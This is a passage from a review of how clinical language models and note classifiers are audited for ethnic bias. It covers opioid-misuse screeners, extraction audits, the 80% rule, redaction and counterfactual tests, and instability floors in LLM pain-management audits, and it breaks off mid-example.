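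*Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) tested a widely used MIMIC-III model, which predicts death from structured measurements such as heart rate, on patients at Stanford. The overall AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the false negative rate rose from 0.75 to 0.81. The ranking of ethnic groups by death rate also differed between the MIMIC-III and Stanford data.

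| Group | Died in hospital, Boston | Died in hospital, Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.8% | 11.9% |
| Black | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Hispanic | 8.1% | 11.4% |
| White | 12.9% | 8.7% |
| Other | 18.7% | 13.5% |

Hispanic patients died less often than White patients in Boston but more often at Stanford. If Hispanic patients had lower scores in the 2020 audit because of lower base rates, a model trained at Stanford might well have gaps in the opposite direction. The gaps could persist if the lower scores came from sparse notes or missed diagnoses instead.

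The Boston model ranked risk less accurately among Black patients than among White patients, both in Boston and at Stanford, even though the two groups had similar death rates at Stanford. The difference grew when Röösli and colleagues retrained the model on Stanford patients. The gap between patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and privately insured patients disappeared when they tested the Boston model at Stanford, but returned after retraining.

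Even two hospitals may provide too little data on the smaller groups. The Stanford data include 354 intensive-care stays by Black patients, about 33 of which ended in death. The model also did not use notes. Staff at different hospitals use different templates and abbreviations, so a similar test of a model trained on notes would have to separate the effect of these differences from the effect of a new group of patients.

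## Audits of classifiers that find conditions in hospital records

Some models detect conditions that patients already have instead of predicting later events. They are useful when the notes mention a condition but the billing codes omit it. For example, Goodman-Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* that the best combination of codes at a Sydney hospital identified only 32% of the patients whose discharge summaries mentioned injecting drug use.

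A model can miss a patient because staff wrote nothing about the condition, or because the model failed to recognize what they wrote. Either problem can be more common in one ethnic group. But an audit can detect gaps in what staff write only if its labels come from a source other than the notes.

### Opioid misuse in two health systems

Thompson, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier*, audited a model that reads hospital notes for signs of opioid misuse. They tested it on its original dataset of 1,000 patients and on 53,974 patients from a second health system. The false negative rate was 0.32 for Black patients and 0.17 for White patients. They compared the groups using bootstrapped 95% intervals and concluded that the classifier was biased.

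*External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* describes an almost identical set of patients from the second health system, Rush University in Chicago. In a questionnaire, 628 of them reported opioid misuse, including 336 non-Hispanic Black and 196 non-Hispanic White patients. If the published FNRs apply to these patients, the classifier missed about 108 of the Black patients and 33 of the White patients. Newcombe's method then gives an interval of 0.07 to 0.22 for the difference between the two FNRs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the FNR for Black patients had been as low as the FNR for White patients, the classifier would have missed about 50 fewer Black patients.

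Base rates do not explain the higher FNR for Black patients either. At Rush, 1.9% of Black patients and 0.8% of White patients reported opioid misuse, and a higher base rate usually leads to a lower FNR. The notes of Black patients who misused opioids may have contained less evidence of it, or the classifier may have been worse at recognizing that evidence.

Thompson and colleagues also used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to check which words influenced the scores, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Machine Learning, Natural Language Processing Addresses Bias*. LIME removes words from a note at random and estimates each word's influence from how the score changes. When each word's influence was averaged over many patients, the top terms in every ethnic group included "heroin" and "substance abuse".

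A model's most influential words can be similar across ethnic groups even when its false negative rates differ widely. Suppose staff write "heroin" in the notes of 80% of White patients who misuse opioids but only 65% of Black patients who do. A model that relies on this word will miss a larger share of Black patients, even though the word has the same influence on everyone's score.

The Black patients whom the classifier missed also had higher risk scores for readmission and death than the missed White patients, and a higher risk score for death than the Black patients whom it found. The classifier may have missed them because notes about very sick patients deal mainly with their other illnesses. Age could also contribute. In the Sydney data, a language model missed 13 of 28 people aged 52 or over who injected drugs (46%) and 14 of 121 younger people (12%). If the Black patients with opioid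 misuse at Rush were older than the White ones, age might explain some of the gap in FNR as well as the higher risk of death.

The questionnaire is a useful source of labels because it can identify patients whose misuse staff never wrote about, but it finds only those willing to disclose it. Frimpong and Hlormenu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, note that stigma and fear of the consequences lead patients to underreport drug use. If underreporting differs between ethnic groups, the FNRs for Black and White patients leave out different shares of the true cases.

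### Removing the gap by recalibration

Thompson and colleagues removed the gap in false negative rates by recalibrating the classifier after training, with little change in the other error rates. *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders* (Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang, 2026) describes the technique as setting a separate threshold for each group.

Adjusting a group's scores and keeping the shared threshold has the same effect as giving that group its own threshold, provided that the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order. For example, if recalibration raises Black patients' scores of 0.40 to 0.50, flagging them at 0.50 afterwards is the same as flagging them at 0.40 before. Because the ranking of patients within the group stays the same, finding more cases also means more false alarms.

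*External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* reports results at different thresholds at Rush for all ethnic groups combined, which give an idea of the trade-offs in choosing a threshold. The counts below are calculated from the published sensitivity and PPV.

| Threshold | FNR | PPV | Missed cases (of 628) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 88 | 266 |
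| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 138 | 190 |
| 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 226 | 120 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the false negative rate by 0.14, almost as much as the gap in that rate between Black and White patients. A small downward shift in Black patients' scores could therefore produce the whole gap, and a small correction could remove it.

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.35 finds about 50 more cases of opioid misuse but adds about 75 false alarms, an increase of 40% in false alarms. The FPR rises only from 0.4% to 0.5% because more than 53,000 patients did not report misuse. The PPV shows the increase in false alarms more clearly, falling from 0.72 to 0.67.

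Recalibration also requires the hospital to know each patient's ethnicity so that it can apply the right threshold, and Zhu and colleagues point out that health records often do not document ethnicity reliably. A threshold chosen to equalize the FNR in one set of patients will almost automatically do so in that set, so the hospital needs to test it on other patients. Recalibration also cannot supply information missing from the notes. If staff wrote nothing about a patient's opioid use, the classifier would probably find that patient only at a threshold so low that it flagged many people without the condition.

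### Screeners in use

A later classifier, SMART-AI, screens for several types of substance misuse at once. *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* reports similar FNRs and FPRs for Black and White patients in 2020. But the classifier was wrong about 29% of the Black patients it flagged (95% interval 26–34%) and 22% of the White patients it flagged (18–26%). Combining the two intervals by Newcombe's method gives a 95% interval of 2 to 13 percentage points for the gap.

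A difference in base rates could explain why false alarms made up a larger share of flagged Black patients than of flagged White patients. If the two groups had equal FNRs and FPRs, Chouldechova's identity would imply that the odds of substance misuse among Black patients in this sample were about 0.7 times those among White patients. The FPR was 3% or less in every group, so a small difference in FPR could also explain the result. With equal base rates and FNRs, an FPR of 1.0% for White patients and 1.45% for Black patients would produce the same difference in false alarms among flagged patients.

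Hospitals want such screeners partly because many patients leave before they see an addiction specialist. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* cites research that links leaving early to a tenfold increase in overdose rates. Frimpong and Hlormenu describe a hospital that used an opioid screener built on SMART-AI in the care of more than 51,000 hospitalized adults. The odds of readmission within 30 days were 47% lower than before the hospital introduced the screener. This was a secondary result of a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could explain it.

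The readmission result is an average over all patients, so a screener could achieve it while missing more cases in one ethnic group. Frimpong and Hlormenu consider opioid misuse the best-audited area of AI for substance use, but the audits they discuss, including Thompson and colleagues', tested models' predictions and did not examine the care each ethnic group received after a screener came into use. Fairness evidence is thinner for alcohol, and they found nothing comparable for the one deployed alcohol tool in their review, which predicts relapse.

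The FNR is hard to measure once a screener is in use, because staff mainly follow up the patients it flags. To find missed cases, a hospital would have to assess some unflagged patients too. At Rush, with a threshold of 0.50, about 138 of 53,400 unflagged patients had reported opioid misuse. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged patients would therefore contain only two or three missed cases, too few to compare ethnic groups. Giving every patient a questionnaire, as Rush did, solves this problem, but a hospital that already does so has less need for a screener.

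### Audits of text extraction

Other audits test whether a program extracts facts equally well from text about different groups. In *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models*, Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2024) combined two language models to decide whether a pathology report describes a tumour that the cancer registry of British Columbia must record. In *Toward structuring real-world data*, Preston, Wei and colleagues (2023) extracted details such as tumour site from the records of cancer patients in the western United States. In *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025) used three systems to find 14 symptoms in notes on Minnesota patients with long COVID. Goodman-Meza and colleagues compared eight language models on their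 discharge summaries and audited the one with the best overall results, Llama 3.3.

Some of the group sizes and error rates in the table are calculated from published percentages.

| Audit | Groups | Measure | Result | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gondara and colleagues | About 1,270 reports on non-White and 10,300 on White patients | FNR; FPR | FNR 0.02 in both; FPR 0.08 non-White, 0.09 White | None |
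| Preston and colleagues | 29 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, compared with White patients | Accuracy for tumour site | 48.3% and 69.6% | None |
| Thakkar and colleagues (LLaMA3) | About 10 Asian, 30 Black and 88 White patients | Recall for symptoms present | 0.74, 0.79 and 0.84 | None by race |
| Goodman-Meza and colleagues | 35 Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander and 114 non-Indigenous patients who inject drugs | FNR | 0.11 and 0.20 | 0.02–0.24 and 0.13–0.28 |

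The largest difference, in tumour site, is probably due to chance. The model was right for 14 of the 29 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients (Wilson interval 31% to 66%). This interval excludes the 69.6% accuracy for White patients, so the difference would be significant if it were the only comparison. But Preston and colleagues examined several groups and a range of tumour attributes, and found no other large difference. When they repeated the comparison on patients from other locations, with more than ten times as much data, the difference fell below 3%.

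Preston and colleagues also checked whether the model was using words that reveal ethnicity, such as surnames and places. These made up less than 2% of the words it weighted most heavily. This is much weaker evidence than the repeat on new patients, because a model can perform worse for a group without using any such words.

In the COVID-19 audit, all three systems had their lowest recall for Asian patients and their highest, or tied for highest, for White patients. One system, BioMedICUS, had a recall of 0.75 for Asian patients and 0.85 for White patients. It uses rules and a medical dictionary instead of learning from examples, so a lack of Asian patients in training data cannot explain the difference. The notes may differ in wording, or the result may be chance. The agreement between the systems adds little evidence of a real difference, because all three were tested on notes from the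 same ten or so Asian patients. The recall figures are also macro-averages, which give each category equal weight, so subtracting them from 1 gives only a rough false negative rate.

In the Sydney audit, the model missed 23 of the 114 non-Indigenous patients who injected drugs and 4 of the 35 Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander patients who did. The false negative rate was therefore 0.09 higher for non-Indigenous patients. The confidence interval for this difference, calculated by Newcombe's method, runs from −0.07 to 0.20, so the true rate could be higher in either group.

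Gondara and colleagues had far more data and found almost no difference, but their ethnic groups are unreliable. The registry does not record ethnicity, so they guessed it from patients' names using ethnicolr, a program trained on US census data, Florida voter records and Wikipedia. It produced a usable guess for only 11,576 of the 30,400 test reports. Like mistakes in recorded ethnicity, wrong guesses can make a true gap look smaller. For example, if 25% of the patients classified as non-White are White, 5% of those classified as White are not, and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, the measured gap will be 70% of the true gap. Indigenous patients with English surnames are especially likely to be misclassified as White.

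The registry has used these models since January 2024, and Gondara and colleagues report that the models' overall performance in use matches the test results. The models process only the reports that an older, rule-based program has marked as likely to be reportable. If that program misses more tumours in one ethnic group, the audit will not detect it.

In the Sydney and Minnesota audits, the labels came from people who read the same notes as the model, so the FNR measures how often the model misses something a human reader would notice. If staff ask one ethnic group about injecting drugs less often, the cases they fail to record will not count as false negatives.

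At Rush, the questionnaire could identify patients whose notes did not mention opioid misuse. This may be one reason Thompson and colleagues found a clearer gap than the extraction audits did, and sample size may be another. With 35 and 114 cases, the Sydney audit had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about 0.21 or larger, so it could easily have missed one of the size found at Rush.

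### The 80% rule

Preston et al. and Goodman-Meza et al. judged fairness by the 80% rule from US hiring guidelines, under which a result is acceptable if the worse-off group's rate is at least 80% of the better-off group's. The guidelines apply the rule to the share of applicants an employer selects. It can mislead when applied to a classifier's errors, especially in small groups.

The result depends on whether the auditor compares sensitivities or FNRs. In the opioid audit, sensitivity was 0.68 for Black patients and 0.83 for White patients. The ratio of these sensitivities is 0.82, so the classifier passes, even though it missed cases almost twice as often among Black patients. It fails if the auditor compares FNRs, because their ratio is 0.53 (0.17 ÷ 0.32). When applied to sensitivities, the rule also allows larger relative differences in FNR for more sensitive models. A model that finds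 95% of cases in one group can find as few as 76% in another and still pass, although its FNR is nearly five times as high in the second group.

A model can fail the rule by chance when a group is small. If the true accuracy for tumour site were 69.6% in every group, the model would still have about a 7% chance of failing in a sample of 29 patients. The chance of at least one such failure grows with each additional group and attribute that an auditor checks.

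A model with a real gap can also pass. Suppose the Sydney model's true sensitivity were 0.80 for non-Indigenous patients and 0.60 for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients, a ratio of 0.75. With 35 cases in the smaller group, and assuming the larger group's sensitivity is measured exactly, the model would still have about a 30% chance of passing. Goodman-Meza and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.90, with an interval of 0.78 to 1.00. They count this as a pass, but the interval includes ratios that would fail.

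The Sydney model failed on one measure for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients, demographic parity, which compares how often a model flags each group. According to counts reported by Goodman-Meza and colleagues, the model flagged 32 of 76 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients (42%) and 91 of 779 non-Indigenous patients (12%). Yet they interpret the published ratio of 0.66 as meaning that the model flagged Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients less often. The published figures for the two groups, 0.579 and 0.883, match the shares of patients whom the model did not flag.

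If the ratio were calculated from the shares of patients the model did flag, it would be 0.28, an even clearer failure. But neither ratio is evidence of a fault in the model. The reviewer found injecting drug use in the notes of 46% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 15% of non-Indigenous patients, so a model that made no errors would also fail, with a ratio of 0.32.

Auditors can avoid most of these problems by calculating an interval for the gap between groups and comparing it with a margin they set in advance. This method accounts for group size and gives the same result for sensitivity as for the false negative rate.

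### Whether a gap carries over to another hospital

The best evidence on this question comes from models that do not use notes. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used data on 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 US hospitals. They predicted death from age, vital signs, laboratory results and whether the patient had come for elective surgery. For the comparison between hospitals, they trained a model on data from one of the ten hospitals with the most stays and tested it on data from another. They then compared the false negative rate for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with the rate for all other patients.

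The median size of the gap was 0.09, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.05 and 0.17. The gap was against the minority group in some pairs of hospitals and against the majority in others. Neither the AUC nor the overall calibration captured this variation, so they cannot replace measuring the gap.

However, chance could produce much of this variation. Singh and colleagues used 1,631 stays from each hospital, of which perhaps 100 ended in death. If 20 of those deaths were in the minority group and the true false negative rate was 0.30 in both groups, chance alone would produce a median gap of about 0.08. When they pooled hospitals into four regions and used 5,000 stays from each, the median gap fell to 0.04, which is also about what chance would produce with three times as many deaths.

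Even the larger gaps between regions are uncertain. When Singh and colleagues applied a model trained in the Northeast to patients in the West, the gap was 0.08, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.20. They report a p-value of about 0.00001 for this gap, but the calculation appears to treat 100 overlapping random samples of the same patients as independent. The study is good evidence that a gap measured at one hospital is a poor guide to the gap an audit will find at another, but weaker evidence that the true gaps differ.

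About a third of the patients in the opioid classifier's original dataset misused opioids, compared with 1.1% at Rush, so the classifier overestimated the risk at Rush. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* recommends recalibrating such models for each new setting. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 changed the FNR substantially, so a correction that suits one ethnic group could make the classifier miss many more cases in another.

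Labels can also differ between hospitals. When Preston and colleagues tested their Oregon model in other states, its score for identifying the type of cancer cell (the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 100 is perfect) fell from 87 to between 78 and 81. Much of the drop occurred because staff at some registries recorded the type more precisely than staff at others. One registry might use "non-small cell lung cancer" where another used "adenocarcinoma", its most common form. If patients from one ethnic group mostly attend hospitals whose recording habits differ from those of the hospitals where the model was trained, an audit could find an ethnic gap even if the model identified the cancer type equally well from everyone's notes.

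## Experiments that change or remove ethnic cues in the text

Some researchers edit clinical notes to try to isolate the effect of a patient's ethnicity, because an audit of real patients cannot separate it from everything else that differs between ethnic groups. They delete or replace the words that identify the patient's ethnicity, leave the rest of the note alone, and observe the model's output. The results depend partly on how much the rest of the note differs between groups.

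### Differences in how staff write about patients

Several US studies have counted words that portray patients negatively. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 history and physical notes from a Chicago hospital for descriptions such as "noncompliant" or "agitated". The odds of finding at least one were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% interval 1.99–3.24), after adjustment for factors including age, sex, insurance and other illnesses. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* (2025) also found higher odds for Black patients in five types of maternity notes.

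Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, used a BERT model to search 13 million notes from a group of five hospitals and their clinics for terms that cast doubt on what a patient says, such as "claims" or "poor historian". About 1.1% of notes on Black patients and 0.7% of notes on White patients contained such a term. Compared with White patients, the adjusted odds were 1.29 times as high for Black patients, about the same for Hispanic patients, and 0.85 times as high for Asian patients.

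*Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* used a much broader definition that includes "reports" and "denies", and found at least one such term in 71% of 54,936 admission notes. The adjusted odds of a note containing one were 1.21 times as high for Black patients. This is weaker evidence of doubt because "denies chest pain" is a standard way to record that a patient has no chest pain.

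Differences in care explain part of these results. In Beach and colleagues' data, 17.6% of notes on Black patients and 9.5% of notes on White patients came from emergency departments. The odds ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.46 after adjusting for age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter, and to 1.29 after also adjusting for department, type of clinician, substance use and severe mental illness. Sun and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.88 after excluding patients diagnosed with mental illness or substance use, and saw no sign that these diagnoses explained their result. They point out that "noncompliant" may describe a patient who cannot afford treatment, so the word can reflect hardship as well as a doctor's attitude. Staff also copy text from older notes, so one doctor's remark can appear many times.

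Programs that detect stigmatizing language can also have different error rates for different groups. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, compared detectors on 5,043 sentences from MIMIC-IV, each containing a potentially stigmatizing word. Human readers judged 71.5% of the sentences about Black patients and 63.7% of those about White patients to be stigmatizing. Detectors trained on thousands of labelled sentences had larger gaps in error rates across sex, age and race than language models given only instructions and a few examples.

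Unlike the other studies, Markowitz found fewer negative emotion words in reports on Black patients than in reports on White patients, in a set of 1.8 million records, according to the University of Oregon's *Study finds bias in how doctors talk to Black, female patients*. This does not necessarily contradict the other studies, because "pain" can count as a negative word and doctors could have written less about Black patients' pain.

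Terms that explicitly cast doubt on a patient's credibility are probably too rare to cause large gaps in a model's error rates. If a model scored single notes and got every note with such a term wrong, but was otherwise equally accurate for Black and White patients, its overall error rates for the two groups would differ by less than half a percentage point, based on Beach and colleagues' figures. Differences in the medical content of notes affect far more of the text.

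### Recovering race from redacted notes

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested whether a model can predict a patient's race from clinical notes stripped of all direct references to it. They used nursing notes on 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III and 29,807 from Columbia University Medical Center in New York, all recorded as Black or White.

They trained a classifier to predict race from single words, then read through its most predictive terms to decide what to remove. They deleted "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White" from all notes. From the Columbia notes, which still contained identifying details, they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that could indicate race.

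The best model combined two classifiers based on word counts and used all of a patient's notes together. It reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. An earlier attempt by other researchers reached only 0.62, but it put all non-White patients into one group.

Some of the predictive words reflect differences in disease. "Sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) predicted that a patient was Black. Others, such as "baptist" at Columbia and "husband" in Boston, reflect religion or family life. In Boston, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women.

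Words about skin were among the strongest predictors of race. "Reddened", "bruising", "pale" and "rash" predicted that a patient was White, although staff should record these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may miss them on darker skin, but they could not check this because they had only the notes. The strongest predictor of Black race in Boston was "mongolian", probably from "Mongolian spot", an older name for a birthmark common in babies with darker skin. The data included newborns, and the redaction had left in at least this one word that almost reveals a patient's race.

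Deleting more words reduced the AUC to 0.76 (without common skin-related words) and 0.73 (without the 25 most predictive words for each race), still well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Information about race is spread over so many words that a hospital could not remove it all without removing much of the medical content. Having a language model rewrite the notes may not remove it either. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) found that a simple word-count classifier could still predict race better than chance from machine-written clinical summaries that rarely mentioned race.

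Adam and colleagues also showed 42 physicians ten redacted notes each, five about Black patients and five about White patients. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly in 54% of 420 answers and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. They were right in 70% of answers about White patients and 37% of answers about Black patients, mostly because they tended to guess "White".

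This is good evidence that a human reader has difficulty identifying race from a single redacted note, but weaker evidence that models can detect what physicians cannot. Adam and colleagues chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had classified wrongly and two on which it was unsure, so the model was also right about half the time on these notes. The physicians also read only one note per patient, while the best model had all of each patient's notes.

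### Repeating biased treatment decisions

A model's ability to infer race does not by itself cause unequal errors. To show how it could do harm, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation that combined real notes with invented treatment decisions:

1. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from MIMIC-III, with their redacted notes.
2. They randomly assigned half of the patients a condition that made them eligible for a treatment, such as acute pain that calls for painkillers. The condition was equally common in both groups.
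3. They made the treatment decisions biased. With a bias of 10 percentage points, for example, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received the treatment.
4. They trained a logistic regression to predict the treatment from the words in the notes and the presence of the condition, using 80% of the patients.
5. They compared its recommendations for Black and White patients among the remaining 20%, and repeated the simulation 100 times.

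The condition was assigned at random, so the notes contained no information about who needed treatment, and race was the only useful information in them. A bias of 10 percentage points in the training data produced a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a bias of 30 points produced a gap of nearly 10.

The model passed on only about a third of the bias, partly because it could not infer race perfectly. It also had to learn from about 3,200 patients which of more than 54,000 words mattered. With more patients, it could probably have passed on more of the bias.

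If every eligible patient needs the treatment, a model that recommends it less often for eligible Black patients has a higher false negative rate for them. An audit that used the recorded treatment decisions as labels would hide part of this gap. The gap also depends on the threshold. At a bias of 10 points, a model that inferred race perfectly would score eligible White patients at 80% and eligible Black patients at 70%. It would recommend treatment for all of them at a threshold of 50%, but would miss every eligible Black patient at a threshold of 75%.

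The simulation shows that a model can still repeat biased decisions after redaction, but not how often real models do so. In real data the bias may be smaller, and the notes usually contain evidence of a patient's need for treatment, which a model can use instead of race.

### How a counterfactual test works

Redaction removes ethnic cues, while a counterfactual test changes them. A typical test has five steps:

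1. Collect a set of notes and the phrases that staff use to mention ethnicity.
2. Make one copy of the set for each ethnic group. In each copy, change the existing mention of ethnicity, or add one if there is none, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Compare the outputs for the same note across copies, either by the average change in the score or by the flip rate, which is the share of notes for which the decision changes.
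5. If the model can give different answers to the same text, run an unedited copy several times to measure how often this happens.

The method avoids the problem of small groups, because researchers can label every patient in a test set as Asian even if only a few dozen are. Since the patients are the same, any difference in predictions between the copies must come from the edit or from randomness in the model.

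van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, applied this test to 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III. They compared three BERT-type models that they had trained on the same notes to predict death in hospital. The models differed mainly in the text they had learned from beforehand. The table shows the average predicted risk of death.

| Model | No ethnicity mentioned | "White" | "African American" | "Hispanic" | "Asian" |
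|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 0.333 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.331 | 0.330 |
| CORe | 0.243 | 0.235 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.238 |
| BioBERT | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

Mentioning any ethnicity lowered the predicted risk in all three models. This may be because patients of unknown ethnicity had a higher death rate, which the models learned to associate with a missing mention. The differences in predicted risk between ethnic groups were at most 0.004, and their direction varied. CORe predicted the lowest risk for patients described as White, and BioBERT for those described as African American.

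Changes this small affect decisions only for patients very close to the threshold. The models differed from each other far more. PubMedBERT's average predicted risk was nearly three times BioBERT's, although their AUCs were similar (0.84 and 0.83). An average change can also understate the changes for individual patients if some scores rise and others fall.

Mentions of ethnicity had more varied effects on the models' predictions of diagnoses. In CORe and, to a lesser extent, BioBERT, the words "African American" lowered the predicted probability of many diagnoses. In PubMedBERT, they raised the probability of hypertension and drug abuse. Some of these associations may help a model predict accurately, because hypertension is more common among Black patients in the United States. For this reason, van Aken and colleagues argue that doctors should help decide which effects of ethnicity are acceptable.

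### Language models and altered vignettes

Audits of large language models mostly use vignettes, short descriptions of invented or adapted cases, instead of full notes. Young and Matthews (2026) ran the largest recent audit of pain treatment, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. They used 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician, and six that they drafted with a language model. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, a man and a woman from each of four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, such as Jamal Washington or Emily Walsh.

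The study tested 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as extended reasoning on or off. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid, producing 58,080 responses in total.

Young and Matthews compared each identity with a White man who had the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole study. When they corrected within each configuration separately, six were significant, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

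Young and Matthews also tested for equivalence. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.25 points. The evidence on opioid offers is less precise. Only 170 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a margin of 5 percentage points, so the audit does not rule out modest gaps in some models.

Such an audit can easily mislead. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating. The models mostly copied it instead of assessing the pain themselves, so an audit with these cases would have found no bias. Later, Google's Gemma 3 appeared to rate the pain of White men slightly lower than everyone else's, but almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. Ratings for the other, Todd Walsh, were in line with the rest. If Greg Baker had been the only name used for White men, the difference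 would have looked like an effect of race.

Model choice mattered much more than ethnicity. When the Q-Pain cases described the patient as a White man, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital therefore cannot rely on an audit of a different model, or even of the same model with different settings.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) measured how often adding an ethnic label changed the urgency level a model assigned. In one fine-tuned model, describing the patient as White changed 4.8% of answers, compared with 4.3% for Black, 4.0% for Asian and 3.4% for Hispanic. Most of the changes for White and Black patients lowered the urgency. Because the label "White" changed answers at least as often as the others, these figures are not evidence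 that the model treats minority patients worse. The changes may mostly reflect sensitivity to any added words.

These results may not apply to real notes. A vignette usually changes only one cue, while real notes also differ from each other in tone, detail and medical content. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues in which race, language and insurance had no harmful effect on priority, but psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use did. If staff mention these more often in one ethnic group's notes, a model could treat that group worse even if the words "Black" and "White" have no effect on its output.

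### The instability floor

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an auditor needs to know how often its decision changes between two runs of an identical prompt (its instability floor). If an audit reports that swapping a patient's ethnicity changed 9% of decisions, we can't tell how much of that is due to ethnicity without knowing this rate.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model changes its decision when it is given the same case again. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a model that made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of the 4,320 comparisons between runs (95% interval 5.6–11.7%). The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs,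 a decision for which the model had no clear criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

The main model gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero removed the variation between repeated runs in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. In a model they accessed through an online service, 2.3% of decisions still changed.

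An auditor might conclude that any flip rate above the floor shows bias and any rate below it shows fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this is wrong, even with unlimited data. If a model says yes to a case with probability p, two runs disagree with probability

floor = 2p(1 − p)

because the answer can be yes then no, or no then yes. If changing the patient's ethnicity changes this probability by δ, the expected flip rate is

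flip rate = average floor of the two versions + δ²

Suppose a model recommends admission with probability 0.2 when a patient is described as Black and 0.3 when the same patient is described as White. If runs are independent, two runs on the same description give different recommendations with probability 0.32 for the Black version and 0.42 for the White version. These are the floors, and their average is 0.37. The flip rate, which compares one run on each version, is 0.38. A difference of 10 percentage points in admissions would matter a great deal to patients, but it raises the flip rate only 1 point above the average floor.

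The flip rate can be lower than the floor if the auditor measures the floor for only one version. If the model gives a positive prediction with probability 0.6 for the first version and 0.7 for the second, the first version's floor is 0.48 and the flip rate is 0.46.

The direction of the changes is much more informative than their number. In the admission example with 1,000 cases, the auditor would expect the model to admit only the White version in about 240 cases and only the Black version in about 140. If ethnicity had no effect, the changes would split roughly evenly. McNemar's test compares the two counts and would easily detect this difference, whereas an auditor could not distinguish the total of 380 changes from the 370 expected by chance. The test can still miss an effect that favours one group in some cases and the other group in others.

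Young and Matthews measured how often their models' decisions changed through randomness alone. When they gave Ministral 3 the same prompt with a new random seed, its opioid decision changed in 16.0% of pairs of runs. When they also changed the name from a White man's to another patient's, it changed in 18.9%. With a different name but the same seed, it changed in only 8.6%, because the two runs shared much of their randomness. Comparing runs with the same seed can therefore make small effects easier to detect, although it did not help with all models.

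If a classifier always gives the same score to the same text, any change in its score after an edit to the text must come from that edit. The result still applies only to the version of the model tested.

### Changed outputs and error rates

Counterfactual tests compare a model's outputs with each other, not with what happened to the patients. Van Aken and colleagues chose this approach because recorded diagnoses and treatments may be biased. The tests therefore cannot measure false negative or false positive rates. A model can pass a test and still miss more cases in one ethnic group, or fail it and have equal error rates across groups.

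Suppose a model reads nursing notes to find patients with pressure injuries, which are areas of skin damaged by long periods in bed. A specialist examines 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients and finds that 100 in each group have an injury. Nurses record redness less often on darker skin, so the words in the notes lead the model to score Black patients 10 points lower than otherwise similar White patients. The hospital flags patients who score at least 50.

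Model A does not use any mention of ethnicity. Model B is identical but adds 10 points when the note describes the patient as Black, which makes up for the missing information.

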